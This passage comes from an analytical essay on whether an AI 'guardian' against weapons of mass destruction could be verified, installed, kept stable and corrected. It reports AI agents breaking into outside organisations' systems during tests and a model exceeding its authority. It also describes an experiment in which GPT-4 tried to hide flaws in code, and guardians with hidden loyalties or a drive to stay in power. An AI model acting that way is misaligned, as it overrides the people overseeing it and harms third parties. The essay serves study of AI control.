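5. When training ends, everyone saves a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anybody alters the model. They regularly check that the running system still matches.
6. Engineers install off switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement.

With this division of work, a conspiracy would usually need people in several teams, including some working for rival governments. This is a considerable advantage over auditing a finished product, and it reduces dependence on detection methods that often fail.

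For rivals to verify the guardian, the leading country would have to reveal how its best AI works. That would teach them how to build one, so the country might refuse for the same reason that it wouldn't hand over the model. Davidson and colleagues mention that auditors could query confidential records through an AI that can't leak them. This would limit what rivals learned, but they would have to trust that AI. It could at least be much simpler than the guardian, and the countries could build it together without revealing anything important.

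### A weaker AI questioning a stronger one

Shulman also suggests that a country that is behind could have its own weaker AI cross-examine the leader's stronger one under rules that make lying difficult. This could work because checking an argument is often easier than finding one, as with the solution to a hard puzzle. The stronger AI might have to say in advance what result would prove it wrong, carry out its experiments on camera and keep its answers consistent over thousands of related questions.

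Researchers can test such rules by ordering an AI to cheat. Shulman describes an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to write programs with hidden flaws. The researchers looked for procedures that would give them useful programs without letting any flaws through. They made some progress but didn't fully succeed. The long-term hope is for rules under which even a superintelligence would fail if it tried to deceive, but would succeed if it told the truth.

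This method suits some of a guardian's work very well. If the guardian claimed that a vaccine plant was making a weapon, China's AI could demand the purchase records, suggest innocent explanations and ask which samples would settle the matter. If the claim were false, the guardian would have to make it fit many facts it didn't control.

Loyalty is harder to test by cross-examination, because there may be no outside facts to check the answers against. Whether the guardian would favour America in a war depends on its dispositions, and a guardian that would do so could answer every factual question truthfully until the war came. Cross-examination is therefore more useful for an AI that publishes evidence and leaves the decision to states than for one that acts on its own authority. Shulman claims only that cross-examination could bridge some of the gap between the two sides, perhaps on a few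 critical questions.

### Whether developers can vouch for their own models

Events in 2026 suggest that a builder's own assurance isn't worth much yet. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its incident report, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

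Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. This is partly encouraging, since the company found a fault and gave up a product because of it. But staying within those limits is the quality a guardian would need most, and OpenAI had been planning to release the model within weeks.

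These cases were failures that left evidence for developers or victims to find. None is known to have involved a hidden loyalty, and a deliberately concealed disposition would probably leave less evidence. A rival would also have to rely on what the builder chose to disclose. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how much a company may hold back from the public, and the Chinese government could expect to see less than METR did unless a treaty gave it the right to see more.

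### Proof is not consent

Even if all these technical problems were solved and every government believed the guardian was impartial, some would still refuse it. North Korea's leaders probably think their survival depends on nuclear weapons, and an impartial guardian might take those weapons away. Proof that it would keep its promises would give them more reason to resist. To a lesser degree, the same applies to any great power that values its freedom to act more than it fears what others might do.

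A powerful builder could pressure such countries into signing, but that wouldn't count as consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Once a state had a decisive strategic advantage, others could hardly refuse it freely, even if it never threatened them. This is another reason to settle the terms while several states can still refuse them.

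Political philosophers have asked what could give an authority the right to rule, beyond the power to do so. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies six tests to a superintelligence with a limited mandate that humans can override and must regularly renew:

- **Legitimacy:** people can understand and accept the reasons for its decisions.
- **Accountability:** somebody can demand an explanation and impose consequences.
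- **Corrigibility:** human institutions can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** the people under it can effectively challenge its power.
- **Subsidiarity:** it handles only what lower levels of government can't.
- **Resilience:** the wider system survives if it fails.

Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, but finds that it still fails four of the tests for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. Independent courts could enforce the limits of the mandate, which would help with subsidiarity, and several AIs that checked one another would make the system more resilient. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to fix, because existing theories assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds.

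The tests also stop working as separate safeguards when applied to a superintelligence. If a central bank explains its thinking badly, legislators can still question its governor and later appoint someone else. But a superintelligence is so much more capable than people that they might be unable to follow its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions.

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem but not the second. This objection seems weaker than Rost suggests for a guardian with a narrow mandate. Courts can use evidence to judge questions such as whether a laboratory is making a banned virus, even if they can't follow the investigator's reasoning.

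The need for secrecy may limit what a guardian can explain to the public more than the difficulty of its reasoning does. The guardian would have to withhold more about more dangerous discoveries, even when defending its own actions. In Bostrom's example of an easily made nuclear bomb, it couldn't explain why it was confiscating glass without telling everyone how to build the bomb. It could show its evidence to a few judges from different countries, but the public would have to trust the judges.

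People might instead judge the guardian by its results, an approach that Rost takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. On this view, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can tell from its record whether it does. Central banks earn trust partly in this way. But twenty years without a catastrophe could mean either that the guardian had prevented several or that there had been none to prevent. It could give better evidence of its success by publishing details of the plots it stopped, if outsiders could check some of them.

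The test of non-domination comes from Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of anyone with unchecked power to interfere in your life, even if they never use it. Even a kind guardian would fail this test. But most of humanity is already unfree in this sense, since a few governments could destroy any city in the world and foreigners have no vote on it. For people in Kenya or Brazil, a guardian might replace several unchecked powers with one. The nuclear states would lose the most and are also the most able to fight its installation.

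Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a democracy's leaders would probably find them more persuasive than the Chinese government would. Rost concedes that this may seem to prejudge the result, but replies that the tests produce mixed results for existing institutions and so aren't simply rigged. This reply supports using the tests for analysis, but it doesn't show that rival states would accept them. Those states would first have to agree on what makes a guardian legitimate, and a state that judged governments mainly by their results might want a different design from one that insisted on elections and courts.

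### What the public trusts

A government that accepted a guardian would also need its citizens to go along, at least where they can vote its leaders out. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, and found that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems. The share was nearly three in five in emerging economies and about two in five in advanced ones. Most of the countries leading AI development are advanced economies, with China as the main exception.

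People also care who controls the AI. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

Neither survey included a question about an AI with authority over governments. Trusting a chatbot to summarise a document is very different from letting an AI disarm the army, so support for a guardian could be much lower. The Pew figures are more useful for comparing possible founders. They suggest that most of the world's public would not at first trust a guardian built by either superpower alone. A coalition in which the United States held most of the votes might face similar distrust, however good its audits were.

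## How fast a guardian could be put in place

Audits, joint training and treaty ratification all take time, and AI progress may not wait for them. How soon anyone could install a guardian depends on four clocks that run at different speeds:

1. **Capability:** how long developers need to build an AI that could outwit a great power.
2. **Enforcement:** how long it takes to build the robots, sensors and weapons it would act through.
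3. **Response:** how long rivals need to notice and do something about it.
4. **Consent:** how long states need to negotiate an agreement, check the system and ratify the result.

One country could install a guardian by force if it finished the work on capability and enforcement before its rivals responded. If a guardian is to be set up by consent, states have to agree to it before one country is so far ahead that the others can no longer refuse.

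### How fast AI could improve itself

The capability clock could run very fast if AI took over AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, model what would happen once AI could do all the research work at a leading company. They keep the company's computing power fixed, so all the progress comes from software, meaning better algorithms and training data. The result depends on three uncertain numbers:

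- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden guess between 2 and 32 times, with 8 in the middle.
- **The return to research, r,** is how many times the efficiency of software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. They guess between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.
- **The distance to the limit** is how far software can improve before there is nothing left to find. They guess between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

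The return to research, r, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, that factor is 0.89, so if the first doubling took 30 days, the next two would take about 27 and 24. With r = 0.5, the factor is 2, so doublings that began at one month would then take two months and four, and progress would keep slowing until the explosion ended.

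Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. Their most speculative input is the limit on software improvement, which they based partly on interviews about how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. Davidson conceded in reply to a commenter that the range for this limit should be much wider, which would make very large intelligence explosions more likely.

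A common objection to an intelligence explosion is that AI researchers would need chips to run experiments. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing one data centre might spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing and an explosion is plausible, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computing almost certainly prevents one.

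The estimate was 2.58 when computing power was counted directly. But bigger models need bigger experiments, and adjusting for this lowered the estimate to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The study has only 27 data points and relies on the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, so it can't settle the question. Much probably depends on whether AI researchers can learn from small experiments what people now learn from large ones.

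Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has a different objection to models of this kind. The models measure research effort in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers always add up to one strong one. That is implausible, since no number of first-year students would do better research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone leaves research held up by the tasks that still need humans, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks.

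Capability and efficiency each have their own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion to sustain itself. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Across that interval, the formula above implies that the next doubling could take anywhere from a third less time than the last to more than twice as long. The explosion happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model ignores the computing that experiments require, so 49% is too high if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right.

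Installing a guardian might not require a self-sustaining explosion, though. Suppose that software efficiency normally doubles every six months, that the first doubling after automation takes only one month, and that r is 0.5, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Software would still double three times in seven months instead of about once. That could give one country a large temporary lead.

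### What the evidence of 2026 shows

An AI's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. According to Tadepalli, it has doubled every four to seven months for frontier models. By the spring of 2026 the best model had reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers readings above that unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure works poorly in the range most relevant to a guardian. METR's tasks also come from software and research, and most of what outwitting a government would involve falls outside those fields.

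*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI already speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps researchers find it. The paper adds these two effects together. If algorithms that are 1% better raise the rate of improvement by more than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself.

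They express this condition in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched, so a self-sustaining acceleration doesn't seem to have begun. But the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out it starting soon.

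Estimates of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work vary widely with what is measured. Each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff using one of its models reported a productivity gain of about four times. In September, Anthropic rated its Claude models as leading 26% of its AI research, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Yet the company found no sustained doubling of progress, and METR estimated that its models' benchmark scores had accelerated by only 1.9 times. Most of the gain in coding speed evidently doesn't lead to faster improvement in models, as one would expect if experiments or human judgement were a bottleneck.

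### What a four-month lead is worth

Leads in AI are currently short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that models anyone can download were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Companies may have stronger systems that they haven't released, so the true lead could be longer.

Suppose one country is four months ahead when automated research makes its progress ten times as fast. In the next four months, it would make as much progress as 40 months would bring at today's pace. That is the time from August 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available, to the end of 2026. Ten times is an optimistic speed, since Davidson and Houlden give only a 20% chance of that much progress in a year. Four months would bring a year of progress at three times today's pace, and less than eight months of progress at METR's figure of 1.9 times.

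The size of the gap also depends on the rival. The table measures it in months of progress at today's pace:

| What the rival does | Gap after four months | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at today's pace | 40 | 220 |
| Speeds up fivefold at once | 24 | 124 |
| Speeds up tenfold after four months | 40 | 40 |
| Speeds up tenfold at once | 4 | 4 |

A rival that follows the same path would speed up four months later, when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. From then on the gap stays at 40 months of progress, but the rival still reaches every milestone four months after the leader. Acceleration therefore makes a lead more valuable but doesn't make it last longer. If the leader builds an AI capable of ruling the world, it has four months to use it before the rival has one too. If the rival instead steals the leader's methods at the start and speeds up at once, it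 will be only 12 days behind.

Suppose the leader wants consent, which takes two years to negotiate. At ten times today's pace, the leader would make 20 years of progress during the talks, and its rival would make nearly 17. The system that foreign auditors examined at the start would be obsolete, and both countries could have built others able to overpower it. Software might well reach its limits before the talks end, in which case the rival would catch up.

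### Building the means of enforcement

A very capable AI could hack into a foreign laboratory, but it would need machines or people there to seize a virus. At first a guardian could use its home country's soldiers, police and drones. To become independent of them, it would need factories, which take much longer to build than software.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three cases: AI improves only software, AI also designs better chips, and AI also automates the whole industry that produces them. They expect the software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and the industrial one to spread it across many countries. So a single company might have the guardian's software ready while still depending on foreign suppliers for the hardware.

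*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates how fast an automated economy could expand. It uses official American data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and assumes that robots do all the work with existing production methods. Such an economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. With robots, it could reinvest far more of its output, and even if it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months.

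Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. Minerals wouldn't run out soon either. An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly, doubling in closer to two years than one.

The start would be much slower than these figures suggest. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double the first time, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

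The existing supply chain falls far short of that. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production has been doubling about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits the output of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. At that rate, a force of one million, about half the size of China's armed forces, would take two years to build. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but Binder's forecast requires it to rise at least 20-fold.

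New data centres and chip factories are also slow to build. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, uses construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre and 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory. AGI might shorten these times by planning better and working around the clock, but physical steps such as letting concrete set would still take time.

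Much faster growth is possible in theory. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an industrial explosion in which AI first directs human workers, then robot factories reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They consider the case for doubling times as short as a week. The first phase would give a guardian its quickest start, because it could direct existing police and soldiers through headsets, but those people could refuse. Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether authoritarian states might have an industrial advantage, so that one of them could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to build robots.

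A short lead matters much less in industry than in software. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times as much production. At that rate, a four-month lead means only about 26% more (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), which isn't enough to overpower anyone.

### Whether a lead could become decisive

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing until nobody could compete with it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how. When every country grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can produce more AI and robots, growth may get faster as an economy gets bigger, and then the biggest economy pulls away. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

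Even then, the leader would need more than half of the world economy. Otherwise, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and by Forethought's figures, a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would bring its share to roughly 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

The better objection is that followers can copy inventions. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are, so most of the new robots would probably come from other countries. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow everyone else only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought this would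 be easier than it sounds, because AIs would replace the people who now leak secrets. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

That is a large proviso, and the Forethought analysis also sets aside military intervention. If a country took ten years to outgrow the rest of the world, its rivals would have that long to stop it. A larger economy would not remove their nuclear weapons, which can reach another continent in about half an hour. To overrule a nuclear power safely, a guardian would need to find its submarines, disable its command systems or shoot down its missiles, and do so almost perfectly on the first attempt. Forty months of software progress might be enough to hack the command systems, but factories would have to build the new sensors and interceptors.

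But a rival's nuclear threat only works if the leader believes it. Launching would be suicidal for the rival, and a guardian might arrive through many small steps, none of them worth a war. The leader's AI might first defend the leader's networks, then those of its allies, and then begin to disable dangerous laboratories abroad. The rival's weapons might no longer work by the time it decided to fight over the next step.

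Control of the chip supply is a safer but slower form of pressure. If the Netherlands stopped selling chip-making machines to the United States, existing data centres would keep running. An embargo couldn't stop a software explosion, which by definition needs no more chips. It would do more to delay the robots and data centres that come afterwards. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. A leading country that expected to double its economy every year might accept that loss.

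Sytsma's simulations suggest that rivals should act early. In them, one of two competing blocs has a lead of 3 to 24 months. In many runs the follower copies the leader and catches up. In others the lead reinforces itself and becomes permanent, sometimes without an intelligence explosion, because the more people use an AI, the more data its developer has to improve it. Countermeasures help much more while the gap is small, and an intelligence explosion is hard to stop once it has begun. Sytsma assumes that nobody loses control of AI and doesn't offer the model as a forecast. But a government that believed the results would have a reason to attack or impose an embargo before it knew whether the other side was building a guardian.

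### The quick route and the agreed route

Getting governments to consent would probably be the slowest step, and two years would be quick. The UN Charter took six years from the first planning to the signing, even though a world war had given governments strong reason to hurry. For a guardian, rival states would also need to audit the AI and train it jointly before they could trust it.

A leader with only a few months before its rivals catch up can't wait that long, and it can't build an independent robot force in those months either. It would have to connect the new AI to its own army, hackers and intelligence services, and give the rest of the world no say until the guardian was in place. The fastest guardian would therefore start out as a national weapon, whatever its builders intended, and it would be the one rivals had the strongest reason to fight.

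Only the work of getting governments to consent can start before the technology exists. They could agree on a mandate now, train auditors and decide who would hold the off switches. But the danger still looks distant to many of them, and once it looks close, the leading country may think it no longer needs the others. MacAskill's proposed convention is meant for the short period in between, with a pause on advances in AI capability while delegates talk. But a country that is four months ahead can pause alone for only four months before it loses its lead. If the talks take two years, its rivals must pause as well, and each side must be able to check that the other has stopped. Agreeing on a guardian therefore requires much the same treaty that supporters of a halt want for its own sake.

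If industry takes several years to build the machines for enforcement, other countries will still have bargaining power for some time after the first superintelligence, which makes their consent to a guardian somewhat more likely. But during those years AI could design dangerous weapons, and no guardian would be strong enough to stop people from using them. A small group could make a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory long before the robots meant to find it were built.

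## Whether the guardian would last, and whether its mistakes could be corrected

Once a guardian had enough robots and sensors to enforce its mandate, it would need to last at least as long as the danger. People would also need a way to correct it, because its founders would probably have written the mandate in a hurry, for weapons that nobody had yet built. These aims conflict, since most of what protects a guardian from its enemies also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

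### How AGI could make an institution permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume AI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but they don't assume superintelligence. The goal could be to preserve democracy, honour a religion or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. The last of these is close to a guardian's mandate. The institution would have to remember its goal, keep acting on it and survive.

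Written records preserve goals badly because later readers can't ask the writers about cases they never imagined, such as how the Bible applies to a new technology. But an AI could learn what an institution's founders meant by discussing difficult cases with them at length, and the institution could store a copy. If officials a thousand years later couldn't tell whether a new device counted as a banned weapon, they could start up the stored copy, explain the device and ask. Error-correcting codes would keep the data intact, and keeping copies on several continents would ensure that some survived any local disaster.

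Making AIs act on the goal is harder, because nobody has solved the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a permanent institution would require solving only an easier version of it. The institution's AIs wouldn't have to be smarter than people. They could be slow and expensive, since the institution could ban unaligned competitors. Their values could also differ slightly from the founders'. An AI that stopped every flagrant weapons project would do its job even if it judged some borderline cases differently from the founders.

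Learning about the world could change an aligned AI's goals along with its beliefs. The institution could therefore keep resetting its AIs to a thoroughly tested version. Where a job needed long experience, more recently reset copies could supervise the experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original AI, give them the arguments in different orders and compare their conclusions. If some idea regularly made the AIs abandon their goal, the institution could keep them away from it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress. A guardian that did this would be very stable, but Bostrom would count the stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

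Finnveden and colleagues consider a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. Natural disasters would rarely threaten it, because AIs don't need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun for years. To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching everyone would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times today's world output. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade, and an economy with AGI could be far larger.

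They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival military power, or escaping into space to do either. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a single hack of a centralised system might do worldwide damage that a decentralised world would avoid.

### What backup copies can protect

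Suppose a guardian keeps three copies of its goal and follows the majority. Each copy has a probability p of being corrupted, independently of the others. The majority is corrupted if exactly two copies are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1%, this is about 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of the risk with a single copy.

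Three copies aren't enough for very long periods. If each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged each year, and the majority repairs any damaged copy at the end of the year, three copies have about a 95% chance of losing the goal within 10,000 years. With eleven copies, the chance is only about 0.04% over a million years. Storage is cheap, so Finnveden and colleagues have good reason to be confident about preserving information, provided the failures are independent.

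Copies that share a flawed goal fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) that the founders made a serious mistake when they wrote the goal. The total risk is then about 5.03% with three copies and 5.001% with five, and no number of copies can bring it below 5%. If chance damage removed the mistake from one copy, the others would outvote it and put the mistake back. Redundancy therefore preserves a mistake as reliably as a sound rule, and it would also preserve a hidden loyalty that somebody planted before the copying. Even AIs trained by separate teams would share a mistake if the treaty itself defined a banned weapon wrongly.

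### Why earlier regimes ended

Few regimes have lasted as long as their founders hoped. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove four common causes of instability.

One is foreign intervention, which a world government would not face because there would be no outside powers. Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Contact alone can also change a country. Japan had almost eliminated guns during its isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

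Ageing and death also bring change, because successors have different ideas. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and the old religion gradually returned after he died. An AI wouldn't age or need a successor. But succession may matter less than Caplan believes. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.

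New technology can also undermine a regime, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. This threat would end once people had invented everything important. Even before then, a new invention would be unlikely to help a powerless group overtake an institution with unlimited numbers of loyal AIs. Finally, most successful coups need soldiers or officials to join in or stand aside, and loyal AIs would do neither.

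These arguments fit a world government better than a guardian with a narrow mandate, which would leave states in place with their own armies, researchers and factories. The guardian would have many more potential enemies than the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and some of them would have superintelligent advisers.

### How long an institution could last

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because one willing to accept complete stagnation could avoid nearly every source of change. To last for trillions of years, it would have to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They consider their arguments about memory and survival solid,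 but they are less sure that AIs would keep their goals, since they can't rule out every source of drift.

All this is about what is feasible. It isn't a prediction that anybody will do it, or a claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives. Most people might refuse to build anything they couldn't later change, or might come to agree on similar goals after enough thought. On the other hand, great stability might need little deliberate effort once people stopped dying and could easily align AI with any goal. The trillions of years hardly matter for judging a guardian, because enforcing a serious mistake for three centuries would be bad enough.

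MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that lasting effects are also fairly likely to come about soon. Some object that, short of human extinction, the effects of what people do now will fade over time, as such effects nearly always have. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball still settles in one slot. History has kept changing because rulers died, couldn't control their successors and faced rivals and surprises, and AGI could remove all of these causes of change. He estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

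His permanent institution would be an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. The army and police would consist of AIs and robots that obeyed the constitution and asked this AGI to settle disputes. From time to time, a stored copy of the original AGI would check whether its successors had drifted. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

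MacAskill points out that none of this requires a single world ruler. Two countries could bind all their military AIs to a treaty in the same way, if each could inspect the other's. If defence became much easier than attack, a balance of power could also last indefinitely, because nobody could conquer anybody else. This is awkward for people who, like Buterin, want to keep power divided, because strong defences would protect every dictatorship that existed at the time as well as free countries.

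### Whether permanent institutions decay

Replying to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and software reliably "rots" even though it doesn't age. He thinks one AI could impose its values on the world only if it became overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, which he doubts will happen. Even then, he says, it would face alien competitors in about a billion years.

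Firms and nations are a weak comparison for a guardian, because they change partly when new people with their own interests take over. An institution run by AIs that it keeps resetting wouldn't change in this way. A guardian installed by agreement among the great powers also wouldn't need a sudden takeover. But if a bad guardian lasted a billion years, people would have to live under it for all that time.

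The point about software is better. Old programs usually stop working because everything around them has changed. A guardian with a fixed goal might similarly fail to recognise a weapon based on science its founders never knew. Its stored original could study the new science before judging, but doing so might change how it judges. Finnveden and colleagues want less-informed copies to check for this, but they admit that a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. So the guardian might reject a correct judgement as drift or accept a corrupted one as learning. It could avoid the problem by stopping science, but that would be an enormous loss.

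It is consistent to fear both that nobody can align AI and that somebody will use aligned AI to make their values permanent. People may eventually solve alignment even if it is hard, though perhaps only the easier version described above. If nobody does, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world.

Hanson's most relevant objection is that a guardian strong enough to prevent lock-in may cause it. MacAskill had already described a "lock-in paradox", in which society must lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in much more. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution should resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as voting. The difficulty for a guardian would be keeping those sources open while blocking changes from all others.

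### Capture or permanent error

Corrigibility is supposed to keep correction possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a broad definition, under which a corrigible AI also keeps its developers or users informed and in control. By this standard, a guardian should accept corrections and also report possible mistakes before anybody asks, such as a suspicion that its definition of a banned weapon is wrong.

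Whoever controls the process for correcting the guardian also controls the guardian. Suppose that after thirty years doctors need a banned virus to treat a new disease. A process that quickly gave them an exception could also give one to a government's weapons laboratory, but a guardian that nobody could change would keep destroying the virus they need.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible AI, which defers to legitimate authorities, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone, including people with malicious aims. It calls combining corrigibility with ethical limits on misuse "an unsolved problem". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also warns that people could use corrigibility to turn an AI from socially beneficial goals to private ones. Somebody must therefore decide who may change the AI, through what process, and in what ways.

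Technical work on corrigibility doesn't remove the need for that decision. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making responsiveness to human control an AI's central aim, and relies on careful governance to prevent misuse. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a mathematical proof that its design would be corrigible and beneficial, assuming mild human vigilance. A successful guardian might undermine that assumption, because after fifty years without an attack, few people would have much reason to keep checking it.

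### Expiry dates

One remedy is to give the guardian a limited term. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI, rather than to people, within 200 years. Until then, its goal of preventing technologies that threaten its work might lead it to suppress the research needed to build that successor. Asked what would happen after the 200 years, Goertzel wrote that he had no idea, and that this was "the whole point", since people would have used the time to decide.

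A 200-year term would do little to limit the damage from an error noticed in the third year. The interim agreement that MacAskill and Hadshar argue for in their work for Forethought would expire much sooner. But even a short term can become permanent, through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. A guardian's founders could do the same if the arrangement suited them, and so could a guardian that had acquired a goal of staying in power.

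An expiry date protects better against mistakes in the guardian's mandate than against misalignment. An aligned guardian would step down when its term ended, even if its mandate had been badly written, but a misaligned one might stay in power.

States could try to enforce the date themselves by running the guardian on chips that need regular outside signatures, as in Buterin's plan. This should work at first. But a guardian that controlled factories could eventually make chips that don't need signatures, so people would have to keep control of those factories.

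The founders would also have to decide what happens if states can't agree when the term ends. If renewal takes two-thirds of the votes, just over a third of the states can end the guardian's mandate, including any that are waiting to build a weapon. If ending it takes two-thirds, just over a third can keep a harmful guardian in place.

### Amendment by a large majority

Requiring a large majority for any change would make capture harder, but it would do the same to correction. Suppose that nine states oversee a guardian. Each has a 70% chance of voting to correct a real mistake and a 20% chance of supporting a proposal that would hand the guardian to one faction. If these invented chances are independent, the results are:

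| Votes needed | Chance of correcting the mistake | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.03% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | Under 0.0001% |

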